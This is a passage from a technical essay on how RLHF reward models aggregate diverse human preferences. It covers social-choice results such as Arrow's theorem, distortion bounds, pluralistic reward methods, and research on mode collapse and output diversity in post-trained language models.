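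A better way of fitting the scores wouldn't help, because the choices don't show how strongly each person prefers one output to the other. If the 80% valued A at 1 and B at 0, and the 20% valued A at 0.9 and B at 1, everyone would choose as before, but the average values would be 0.98 for A and 0.20 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any method that learns only from choices of this kind, there is a population for which the method's scores rank outputs differently from their average values.

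They also give a condition under which the Bradley–Terry order does match the average values. People's deviations from the average value of an output must be independent and have the same distribution for every output, like ordinary noise. This is plausible for differences in taste about wording, but it fails for the grant, where the deviations are large for one kind of answer and always come from the same people.

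The average isn't obviously the right goal either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a system that gives full weight to the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. The low-income students have an extreme preference for good reason, but such a system would give just as much influence to a group that feels strongly about suppressing some topic.

### Arrow's theorem and the incentive to misreport

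In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings must have some defect of this sort. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) sets out his conditions for readers in AI:

- The method works for any set of individual rankings.
- It produces a preference that is complete and transitive.
- If everyone prefers s to s′, so does the group.
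- The group's preference between s and s′ depends only on how individuals rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

With three or more outputs, the only methods that meet all four conditions copy the ranking of a single person, a dictator.

A reward function always gives a complete and transitive order, so a reward model that learns from several people must violate one of the other conditions or have a dictator. Under the assumptions of the Borda theorem, it violates independence. Suppose the 40% who like the mild curry come to prefer the spicy one to plain rice, and now rank the recipes B, A, C. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but everyone now prefers A to C, so A's Borda count rises from 0.60 to 0.80 and overtakes B's, which is still 0.70.

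Arrow's theorem matters less when preferences have some structure. In the curry example, everyone has an ideal level of spiciness and likes a recipe less the further it is from that level. Ties aside, majority voting among such people never produces a cycle, so it meets the other three conditions. The theorem therefore shows that no method can handle all populations, not that every population has irreconcilable preferences.

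A violation of independence also gives people a reason to lie. Suppose the 40% really rank the recipes B, A, C. The spicy curry wins if they choose honestly, but if they claim to prefer plain rice to it, they lower its Borda count from 0.80 to 0.60 and their own favorite wins. Contractors who label outputs for pay have little to gain from this, but users who rate a chatbot's answers might benefit, especially if they coordinate.

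One defense is to fit a separate reward function to each labeler and combine them with a median instead of an average. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes one such method, Kleine Buening and colleagues' Median-of-MLEs, as approximately strategyproof, meaning that labelers can gain little by lying. Suppose five labelers' reward gaps between two outputs are 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1. If one of the last two exaggerates to −100, the average drops from 0.2 to −19.6, but the median stays at 1. The median would also ignore the −100 if it were true, so this protection harms people like the low-income students.

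*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) cautions that training differs from voting in ways that affect how such results carry over. An election has a fixed list of candidates, while a reward model has to score outputs that nobody has compared. Voters live with the result, but labelers often don't use the model they help train. A labeler who judges ten times as many pairs as another also gets ten times the influence, which few elections would allow.

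### Unanimity in a limited reward model

The Borda count at least respects unanimity. If everyone prefers s to s′, then s beats any third output at least as often as s′ does, and it also beats s′, so s has the higher count. But a real reward model can't give every output an arbitrary score, so this guarantee can fail.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studied reward models that compute a weighted sum of the coordinates of an output's embedding, and assumed that each person's preferences also follow such a sum. It tested two axioms. Pareto optimality requires the reward to agree with any unanimous preference, and pairwise majority consistency requires it to reproduce the majority's preferences whenever these form a ranking. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can violate both, even though every person's preferences have the same form as the model.

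*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure of unanimity using an example with only one person. Suppose outputs have two coordinates, x and y, and the person values them at 0.5x + y. The outputs (1, 0), (−0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0) have values of 0.5, 0.05 and 0. The reward model scores outputs as w₁x + w₂y, where the weight vector (w₁, w₂) must have length 1. The best-fitting weights are about 1.00 for x and 0.05 for y, which give the three outputs scores of 1.00, −0.09 and 0. The model therefore ranks the third output above the second, although the only person it learned from prefers the second.

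This happens because two of the three comparisons involve the output (1, 0), which differs from the others by about 1 in x. Putting nearly all the weight on x lowers the loss for those two comparisons by much more than it raises the loss for the third. Real training doesn't fix the length of the weights, but disagreement limits it in a similar way. If people disagree about a direction in the embedding, large scores along it give the minority's choices a probability near zero, which raises the loss.

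A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem in principle. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. Their counterexamples place two outputs extremely close together in the embedding, and the polynomial one needs more outputs as the degree rises. The theorems therefore show that unanimity isn't guaranteed, but they don't show that large reward models often reverse unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy consider unanimity most relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, because large groups of people are rarely unanimous.

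*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for fitting weighted sums. The algorithm violated both axioms less often than the Bradley–Terry loss did, and it also works with incomplete rankings and Condorcet cycles.

### Changing the labels or the loss

Some researchers reply that these problems come from how developers collect and weight comparisons, not from the single score. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Xiao and colleagues (2025) proved that RLHF is consistent with majority preferences if a single evaluator labels each pair.

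The simplest case is when each label matches the majority's preference. The spicy curry then wins both of its comparisons, the mild curry wins one, and plain rice wins none, so the Borda counts are 1, 0.5 and 0, which order the outputs as the majority does. The same holds for any number of outputs if the majority's preferences form a ranking, because each output then beats exactly those below it.

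But each label must match the majority's preference. If a different random person labels each pair of recipes, all three labels match it only 36% of the time. A developer who wants this guarantee has to collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This is worse for the low-income students, because the reward model then learns that everyone prefers the answer without the grant.

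*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) instead changes the loss so that training imitates other voting rules. The Copeland rule ranks outputs by how many others they beat in a majority vote. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual preferences between pairs. Both rank the spicy curry first, the mild one second and plain rice last. An and colleagues think developers should choose among such rules openly, and note that the choice trades off the axioms a rule satisfies against the stability of training.

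Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and a reward that is a weighted sum, but they rescale the difference between the two embeddings in each pair to the same length. They also assume that the comparisons cover all directions in the embedding equally. With at least two voters who have different preferences, the best-fitting reward then respects every unanimous preference, even between outputs that nobody compared. Covering all directions isn't enough if the lengths vary unfavorably. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* says they also secure majority consistency, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can fail even in this ideal setting.

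They aren't sure this failure is bad. If 51% of voters prefer one direction and 49% another, majority consistency requires the reward to follow the first group completely, then switch completely to the second if 2% of voters change sides. They suggest that a compromise would be better in many applications.

### How much average value a method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much value can be lost by learning from choices alone. In its model, each user assigns each output a value between 0 and 1, and chooses s over s′ with probability σ(θd), where d is the user's value for s minus their value for s′, and θ is how sensitive choices are to that difference. A method's distortion is the highest average value any policy could achieve, divided by the average value of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest.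 A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average value they could have had.

In this model, choices carry some information about strength of preference, because people who care little make more mistakes. In the Pell Grant example, the 80% barely care whether an answer mentions the grant. With θ = 1, they choose the answer without it only 52% of the time, and the other 20% choose that answer 27% of the time. The answer without the grant wins 47% of all comparisons, so the reward model correctly scores the answer with the grant higher. With θ = 10, people make fewer mistakes, so the answer without the grant wins 58% of comparisons and the reward model wrongly scores it higher.

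The information is incomplete because σ flattens out. Near d = 0, each unit of value moves the choice rate by θ/4. The largest possible difference, d = 1, moves it by only σ(θ) − 1/2. Per unit of value, tiny differences can therefore count more than the largest ones by a factor of

(θ/2) · (1 + e^(−θ)) / (1 − e^(−θ))

This factor is about 1.08 for θ = 1 and 2.53 for θ = 5. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method that gets one comparison from each user can guarantee distortion below this factor. Nash learning reaches this limit, but training on a Bradley–Terry score does not.

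| Method | Distortion when the policy can be anything | Distortion when it must stay near the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | at least about θ/2 | at least about θ/2 |
| Nash learning | about θ/2 | about θ/2 |
| Bradley–Terry score | between about θ and a multiple of θ² | can grow exponentially with θ |

The approximations in the table hold for large θ. If the two outputs in a comparison aren't independent samples, a Bradley–Terry score can do even worse, and θ alone doesn't limit how much worse.

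These figures describe the least favorable population, not a typical one. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, analyzes RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps scores within a fixed range, and concludes in its subtitle that RLHF "is a decent utilitarian aligner". It focuses on the mismatch between the outputs in the training comparisons and those the model writes before RLHF. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, so the reply looks more like a refinement of the earlier result than a rejection of it.

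### Keeping people's preferences apart

Other remedies keep more than one score per output, or more than one policy. The table shows what they would do in the Pell Grant example if there were no KL penalty and the developer had somehow learned everyone's values.

| Rule | What the model writes | Value for the 80% | Value for the 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Bradley–Terry score | no grant | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
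| Low end of each output's range of values | grant | 0.90 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One person's reward function, chosen at random for each answer | grant in 20% of answers | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | grant in 91% of answers | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Reward that depends on the user | grant only for the 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

**A distribution of scores.** Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is a reward model that gives each output a range of possible scores. In one version, it outputs a mean and a variance, and the probability of choosing s over s′ is

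Φ((μ − μ′) / √(v + v′))

where μ and v are the mean and variance for s, μ′ and v′ are those for s′, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's model with a different amount of noise for each output. A high variance is meant to indicate that people disagree about an output, not that the data are too few, so it needn't shrink as the data grow. Another version gives probabilities for a list of evenly spaced scores.

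They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, where labelers judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model's training data didn't include which criterion applied to which pair, but the mixture still showed in its scores. In the mean-and-variance version, the outputs themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores when the data covered only helpfulness, 77% for only harmlessness, and 53% for both.

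Siththaranjan and colleagues then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into writing something harmful. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful. The distribution rows are from the version with evenly spaced scores.

| Training data and score | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
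| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distribution, scored by its 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each response by the low end of its distribution, which penalizes a response that does well on one criterion and badly on the other. Using the distribution alone didn't help. When the hidden context is a labeler's identity, the same rule gives the most critical people something close to a veto. The percentile determines how small a group can have this power, and the rule treats students who need a grant the same as people who object to any mention of evolution.

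A developer could also keep several reward functions and weight them so that the functions that prefer s to s′ have a total weight equal to the share of people who prefer s to s′. In the curry example, two functions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce every choice rate exactly, which no single score can do.

Pooled comparisons often can't determine such a set. Suppose that in one population, half of people rank three outputs A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, so B is everyone's second choice. In another, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, so A is everyone's second choice. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a general result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons can't identify hidden types of labelers and that rankings of at least three outputs are necessary. A record of who made each choice would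 also help in this example, because people who choose A over B also choose B over C in the first population but C over B in the second.

The developer then has to turn the set of reward functions into a policy. Choosing one person's reward function at random for each answer is a form of random dictatorship, which *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses as its main example of a strategyproof rule. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if they are picked, and then an accurate report serves them best. But the weights still have to come from some population, and forty contractors, the company's paying customers and everyone the answers might affect would each give different weights.

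**Protecting the worst-off group.** Another approach, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the policy to maximize the average reward of whichever group has the lowest. In the Pell Grant example, the best policy mentions the grant in 91% of answers, and both groups get an average reward of 0.91. Group size doesn't affect this rule, so a small gain for a few users can outweigh a large loss for many. Suppose 99% of users value one answer at 1 and another at 0.3, while the remaining 1% value them at 0.1 and 0.2. Under this rule, the policy always gives the second answer, so 99% of users each lose 0.7 while the other 1% each gain 0.1.

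The rule also needs the groups' rewards to be on a common scale, and fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to each group doesn't provide one. Without some other way to compare the groups, "worst off" has no clear meaning.

**A reward that depends on the user.** If the reward model receives information about user z along with the prompt, it can learn R(s; p, z), and the language model can give different people different answers. This is the only rule in the table that gives everyone their favorite. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a method for users who belong to several overlapping groups, such as people over 60 and people with children. The method works directly with comparisons instead of fitting a reward.

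Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over outputs for each group. When a user arrives, it mixes the distributions of all the user's groups, collects one comparison from the user, and updates those groups. Each group eventually gets the best distortion bound that Gölz and colleagues proved possible for a whole population, measured against the best single policy for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite output, and the policy is allowed to move far enough from the reference to produce it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

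Brodkey and colleagues tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as the true values and simulated one comparison per person. In a second test, a language model played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group; lower is better.

| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
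|---|---|---|
| Policy that depends on the user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm, one policy for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee example, training one policy on everyone's preferences left the worst-served group further from its best result than serving coffees at random did. In the sky example, random answers did badly partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong. Both examples involved only choices among a few fixed options, and no one trained a language model to write new text. The simulated people also always chose the option they rated higher, a case the theory's guarantees don't cover.

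Someone has to define the groups before training starts. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data. Low-income students benefit from such a method only if the system has data on their income or something closely related to it, which some of them may prefer not to disclose.

Letting each user's preferences decide that user's answers can also conflict with what everyone wants. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to RLHF. The theorem shows that no rule that works for all preferences can always respect unanimity and also let at least two people each decide one matter of their own. Suppose a chatbot could make crude jokes to Ann, to Ben or to neither. Ann dislikes the jokes but thinks they would be worse for Ben, so she would most like neither of them to hear the jokes, and would rather hear them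 herself than have Ben hear them. Ben enjoys the jokes but would enjoy Ann's embarrassment even more, so he would most like Ann to hear them, and would rather hear them himself than have neither hear them. If Ann decides about her own chatbot, joking to her is ruled out because she prefers neither. If Ben decides about his, joking to neither is ruled out because he prefers to hear the jokes. Joking to Ben is ruled out too, because both would rather the jokes went to Ann, so no option is left. A developer who personalizes rewards avoids this by ignoring what people think about the answers others receive, which is hard to defend when one user asks for help in deceiving another.

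## Preferences about the mix of outputs

A reward function scores one output at a time, but people also care about how a model's outputs vary. If a user asks a language model to flip a coin, "heads" is a good answer, but a model that always says "heads" is useless for flipping coins. A parent who asks for a bedtime story every night doesn't want the same one each time. And if a million students ask for a speech for a debate on compulsory voting, a model that always argues the same side gives them all the same case, even though each speech may be good.

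These preferences concern the policy π, not any single output s, so comparisons between single outputs say nothing about them.

### Why a mix can't beat its best member

Suppose a policy π follows policy π₁ with probability λ and policy π₂ otherwise. It then writes each output with probability λ · π₁(s | p) + (1 − λ) · π₂(s | p). Multiplying by R(s; p) and adding up over all outputs gives

E[R] under π = λ · (E[R] under π₁) + (1 − λ) · (E[R] under π₂)

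So expected reward is linear in the policy. A mix always falls between its two parts and can't do better than the higher one.

A reward function can rank a fair coin above both a policy that always says "heads" and one that always says "tails" only if the average of R(heads; p) and R(tails; p) is greater than each of them, which is impossible. At best, it can make the two rewards equal. But then every policy gets the same expected reward, so the reward does nothing to make the coin fair or keep it fair during training.

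Preferring a fair coin to one that always lands the same way violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Nash learning can require a mix of outputs when preferences form a cycle, but it doesn't favor the fair coin here, because heads and tails tie and so every policy ties with every other.

The same problem arises between prompts. Suppose a developer wants a model to treat jokes about two political parties alike, either writing both or declining both. The training objective averages over prompts, so the two consistent combinations, R(joke; p₁) + R(joke; p₂) and R(decline; p₁) + R(decline; p₂), would each have to exceed both of the inconsistent ones, R(joke; p₁) + R(decline; p₂) and R(decline; p₁) + R(joke; p₂). No rewards can meet this requirement, because the two consistent sums add up to the same total as the two inconsistent ones.

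### What the KL penalty preserves

The KL penalty makes the training objective J nonlinear. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits it into two terms:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(s | p) · log π_ref(s | p)

H(π) is the entropy, which is zero for a policy that always writes the same output and largest for one that writes all outputs equally often. Because of this term, a mix of outputs can score higher than always writing any one of the outputs in it. For example, if "heads" and "tails" have equal rewards and the reference policy writes each half the time, the best policy also writes each half the time.

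The other term favors whatever the reference policy often writes. If the reference outputs "heads" 80% of the time and both answers get the same reward, the best policy also outputs "heads" 80% of the time for any β, because equal rewards cancel out of the formula for π*. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) emphasize this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* for tasks where every correct answer gets the same reward. In such tasks, weakening the penalty never makes a rare correct answer more common relative to a frequent one. For the best policy to output each answer half the time, the reward for tails would have to be higher by β · log 4, or 0.14 with β = 0.1. No labeler prefers tails by that amount, and a different reference or β would require a different bonus.

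A low β also magnifies small gaps in reward. If 50.25% of labelers prefer one story to another, the two rewards differ by only 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues use β = 0.001 as an example of a weak penalty. At that value, if the reference model writes both stories equally often, the best policy writes the more popular one about 22,000 times as often as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the KL penalty prevents collapse because every output the reference can write keeps a nonzero probability. That is correct, but a story that appears about once in 22,000 outputs is little use to someone who wants variety.

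GX-Chen and colleagues add the missing bonus by raising the rewards of good outputs that the reference model rarely produces, so that the best policy produces all good outputs equally often. They report more diversity with no loss of quality. The developer still has to decide which outputs count as good and whether they should be equally likely, as the two results of a coin flip should be.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the expected-reward objective itself and describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each output's reward by the probability that the policy writes it, so that rare outputs get more reward. The policy then writes outputs in proportion to their original rewards, so rewards of 3 and 1 lead to shares of 75% and 25%. But these shares depend on the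 constant c(p), which comparisons within a prompt can't determine. Adding 10 to both rewards would change the shares to 54% and 46%.

### Matching the labelers' shares

One could instead train the policy to reproduce the labelers' disagreement. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a case where 51% of labelers prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A policy trained only to maximize expected reward gives only the first answer, even if the reward model is perfect.

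The KL penalty doesn't fix this in general. With β = 1, the trained policy's odds are the labelers' odds multiplied by the reference's odds. If 60% of labelers prefer s₁ to s₂ but the reference produces s₁ only 10% of the time and s₂ otherwise, the trained policy produces s₁ 14% of the time. Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where a minority's preferences have almost no effect on the policy.

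They want the policy to satisfy

π(s | p) = exp(R(s; p)) / Σ exp(R(s′; p))

where the sum runs over all outputs. With two outputs, these probabilities equal the choice rates under the Bradley–Terry model. With three outputs that have Luce weights of 4, 2 and 1, the policy writes them 57%, 29% and 14% of the time.

To find a penalty that leads to this policy, suppose training adds a term g(π), which depends only on an output's own probability π, to that output's reward. At the best policy, R + g(π) + π · g′(π) must be the same for every output, since otherwise moving some probability from one output to another would raise the total. The policy we want has R = log π plus a constant, so

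g(π) + π · g′(π) = −log π + constant

The left side is the derivative of π · g(π). Integrating and dividing by π gives g(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The terms with C₁ and C₂ add the same amount to the objective for every policy, so we can drop them. The average of the remaining term, −log π, is the entropy, so Xiao and colleagues' objective is J with β = 1 and a uniform reference.

Nearly all possible outputs are nonsense. OPT-1.3B, one of the models trained, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which gives about 10^47 strings of ten tokens. Even if a sensible answer scores 20 points higher than a nonsensical one, the policy makes it only about 500 million times as likely, so the far more numerous nonsensical strings still get most of the probability. In the first attempt with this model, perplexity (which is lower for more predictable text) was 2,343.56, compared with 7.24 for standard training.

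They therefore applied the new term only to outputs that were reasonably likely under the reference model and kept the KL penalty for the rest. On Llama-2-7B with β = 1, they measured the divergence between the policy's odds for pairs of responses and the odds implied by the reward model. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57, but entropy, their measure of diversity, also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79. Perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and the average response more than doubled in length.

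Matching is also the wrong goal for many prompts. In the earlier medical example, only 60% of labelers chose the correct dose over the overdose, so a matching policy would recommend the overdose 40% of the time. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts with no single correct answer. Even for those prompts, the share of people who prefer an output may not match how often they want it. Everyone might prefer one bedtime story to another and still want the other one occasionally. Matching also works on exact texts, so if the model can express one view in a hundred equally good ways and another in only ten, the first view gets ten times the share.

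### How much variety do trained models lose?

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how the diversity of outputs from Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, changed during its training. They generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured diversity as the average distance between the outputs' embeddings. The Think version of the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the Instruct version answers directly. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

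| Training stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example outputs | −62 | −38 |
| DPO on comparisons | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38 | 34 |

In both versions, imitation reduced variety the most. The Think version learned from the outputs of only two other models, which left little variety for DPO to remove. The Instruct version learned from more varied examples and lost much more variety during DPO. Language models judged some of the comparisons for the Instruct version, so these results don't isolate the effect of human preferences.

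Karouzos and colleagues also examined models that went straight to reinforcement learning, without imitation or DPO. These kept 93% of the original diversity on average, although their training had no KL penalty. This is consistent with the linearity result, under which the best policy needs no variety but training can still preserve it. A checker that gives every correct answer the same reward doesn't favor any particular mix of correct answers. These models were also much less accurate, solving 50–61% of problems on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, compared with 93% for the Think version.

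Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, 57–64% of the drop in variety remained for mathematics and 83% for a test of following precise instructions, but less than 10% for one programming test. For creative writing, 16 stories from the original model were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, compared with 2.6 for 16 from the trained models. Yet an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. This training therefore helps a reader who wants one story but may hurt a reader who wants many different ones.

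Different models may also resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models and reported that they formed two clusters, in which time is a river or a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. It found that 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river, but only 13.6% mentioned a weaver, fewer than mentioned a sculptor or a pickpocket. The responses were concentrated, but around one dominant metaphor with many rare ones rather than in two clusters.

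Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the baseline in *Artificial Hivemind*. That paper treats a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compares it with the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, typically about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, and 20–32% of those pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither paper includes a sample of human answers, which might also be similar. People have long compared time to a river, for example. Both papers studied finished models, so their results don't show that preference training caused the similarity.

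Trained models can also have too much variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs were more diverse than the texts they were supposed to resemble, and that further fine-tuning could correct both too little and too much diversity.

### The objective or the labelers?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that much of the loss comes from labelers, who favor familiar text. They write the learned reward as

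R(s; p) = R_true(s; p) + α · log π_ref(s | p)

where R_true is the output's real quality and α measures the bias toward text that the reference model finds likely. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer in which people had rated both responses equally correct. The more predictable response tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model measured predictability.

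With this reward, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(s | p)^(1 + α/β) · exp(R_true(s; p)/β). Suppose two jokes are equally funny and the reference writes one four times as often as the other. If labelers are unbiased (α = 0), the ratio stays at 4 to 1 for any β, so the objective causes no loss of variety. If α = β, the ratio rises to 16 to 1. Even without this bias, a small real preference for one joke can reduce variety when β is low.

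The measured bias may have a modest effect, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α using log-likelihood per token, whereas their formula uses the log-probability of the whole output. For two jokes of 20 tokens each, an α of 0.57 per token and β = 0.1 raise the ratio of their probabilities from 4:1 to about 6:1. Putting 0.57 directly into the formula gives about 11,000:1. The estimate may also partly reflect real differences in quality, since predictable text is often clearer and equally correct answers can differ in clarity.

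Language models that act as judges similarly favor text they find easy to predict, according to evidence cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026). The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely strengthens its preference for predictable text as a judge. If so, most of a judge's bias toward predictable text existed before post-training.

Much of the variety seems to survive in the trained model. *Verbalized Sampling* tests prompting a model for several responses with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee. This raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. People rated the diversity of jokes at 3.01 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.83 when the model wrote one joke at a time. Asking for a list of jokes without probabilities got 2.93, so the probabilities added little in that case.

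Schaeffer and colleagues also got more varied metaphors by rewording the prompt. The most effective wordings reduced the share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training can't solve the problem on their own, but the only such change they tested was stopping the Think version from writing out its reasoning.

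### Conversations and the reward hypothesis

In a conversation, the value of a reply depends on what happens later. Suppose a user asks for help with a tax form but doesn't name a country. The model could guess the country and be right 60% of the time. If the conversation is worth 1 after a correct guess and 0.2 after a wrong one, guessing is worth 0.68 on average. The model could also ask which country the user means and then answer correctly, which is worth 0.9 because asking adds a small delay. Asking is then better, though a labeler who sees only the question may find it unhelpful. But if the model would answer poorly after asking, and the conversation would be worth only 0.5, guessing is better, so no fixed score for the question can be right for every policy that might write the next reply.

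Reinforcement learning usually gives a reward at each step and maximizes the expected sum. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximizing such a sum covers everything we mean by goals and purposes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that whether this is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means.

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton defended a related claim in 2021, that maximizing reward is enough to produce intelligence. According to *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), they held that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regarded methods with several objectives as solutions for special cases and preferred a general method based on one reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* argues against both relying on a single number and preferring such a general method.

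Whether a summed reward can express a goal depends partly on what information the reward uses. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks of each of three kinds have no Markov reward: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of possible courses of events. It also provides efficient algorithms that find such a reward or show that none exists. For example, no Markov reward can express the task of treating jokes about two parties alike if the situation includes only the current request.

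Attitudes to risk can cause the same difficulty. Suppose someone values a conversation at the square root of the number of good replies, so one good reply is worth 1 and two are worth 1.41. A summed reward can reproduce this by giving 1 for the first good reply and 0.41 for the second, but only if it can depend on whether an earlier reply was good. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives only one counterexample for each kind of task, and works out exact conditions for three other ways of ranking policies.

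A reward that scores one reply at a time can still capture preferences about the mix of replies within a conversation. The prompt p can contain everything said so far, so the reward for the last reply can be any score for the whole conversation. For example, if one user asks for jokes about both political parties, the reward can depend on whether the model treated the parties alike. This isn't possible if two users each ask for jokes about one party in separate conversations.

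*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that whether the reward hypothesis holds depends on what "goal" means. If the goal is a policy that always takes the same action in the same situation, the hypothesis is trivially true, because the reward can be +1 for that action and −1 for any other. This argument doesn't cover a policy that chooses between actions by flipping a fair coin. If goals are rational preferences, a summed reward may not be enough, and a multiplier that scales later rewards may also be needed. For example, a multiplier of 0 after a harmful reply would prevent later helpfulness from making up for the harm.

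*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives the exact conditions on preferences under which the hypothesis holds. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), preferences can be expressed by a Markov reward if and only if they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth. Roughly, the fifth axiom requires that putting the same first step before two possible futures can change the preference between them only by scaling its strength by a set factor. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* stresses that such a reward can't express goals with incomparable outcomes, like the two condolence letters. It also can't express the wish for a fair coin, as long as each flip counts as a separate outcome.

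### Scoring sets of outputs

A defender of the single score can reply that the outcome being scored should include more than one output. Suppose the outcome is two coin flips, one for each of two users, and the reward is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they are the same. A policy that says "heads" with probability h then has an expected reward of 2h(1 − h), which is highest at h = 1/2. The fair coin is now the only best policy, and the reward is still a single number.

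This works because the probability of a set of independent outputs is the product of the policy's probabilities for each output, so the expected reward is no longer linear in the policy. The independence matters because a policy that wrote both flips together could always write "heads" for the first user and "tails" for the second, and get the full reward of 1 without any randomness.

The outcome can even include every answer the model gives to every user, so the reward can favor equal treatment of the two parties. The defender is therefore right that preferences about the mix don't rule out a single number. But that number scores a set of outputs, so it is not R(s; p), and developers can't learn it from comparisons between single outputs.

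Directly learning preferences about the mix takes a lot of work. A hundred candidate outputs make 4,950 pairs, but about 75 million sets of five and almost 3 quadrillion pairs of such sets. A reward model could generalize from a small sample of these, but for each choice a labeler would have to read ten outputs instead of two. It is also hard to judge balance from a small set. Someone would have to check about 200 speeches to have an 80% chance, at the usual 5% significance level, of distinguishing a model that argues for compulsory voting 60% of the time from one that does so half the time.

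Preferences about whole conversations are similarly hard to collect and learn from. A labeler may read ten replies to make one choice, and the choice doesn't show which reply led to it. Users also respond to what the model says, so conversations with an old policy may be a poor guide to conversations with a new one, and developers need to collect more as training proceeds.

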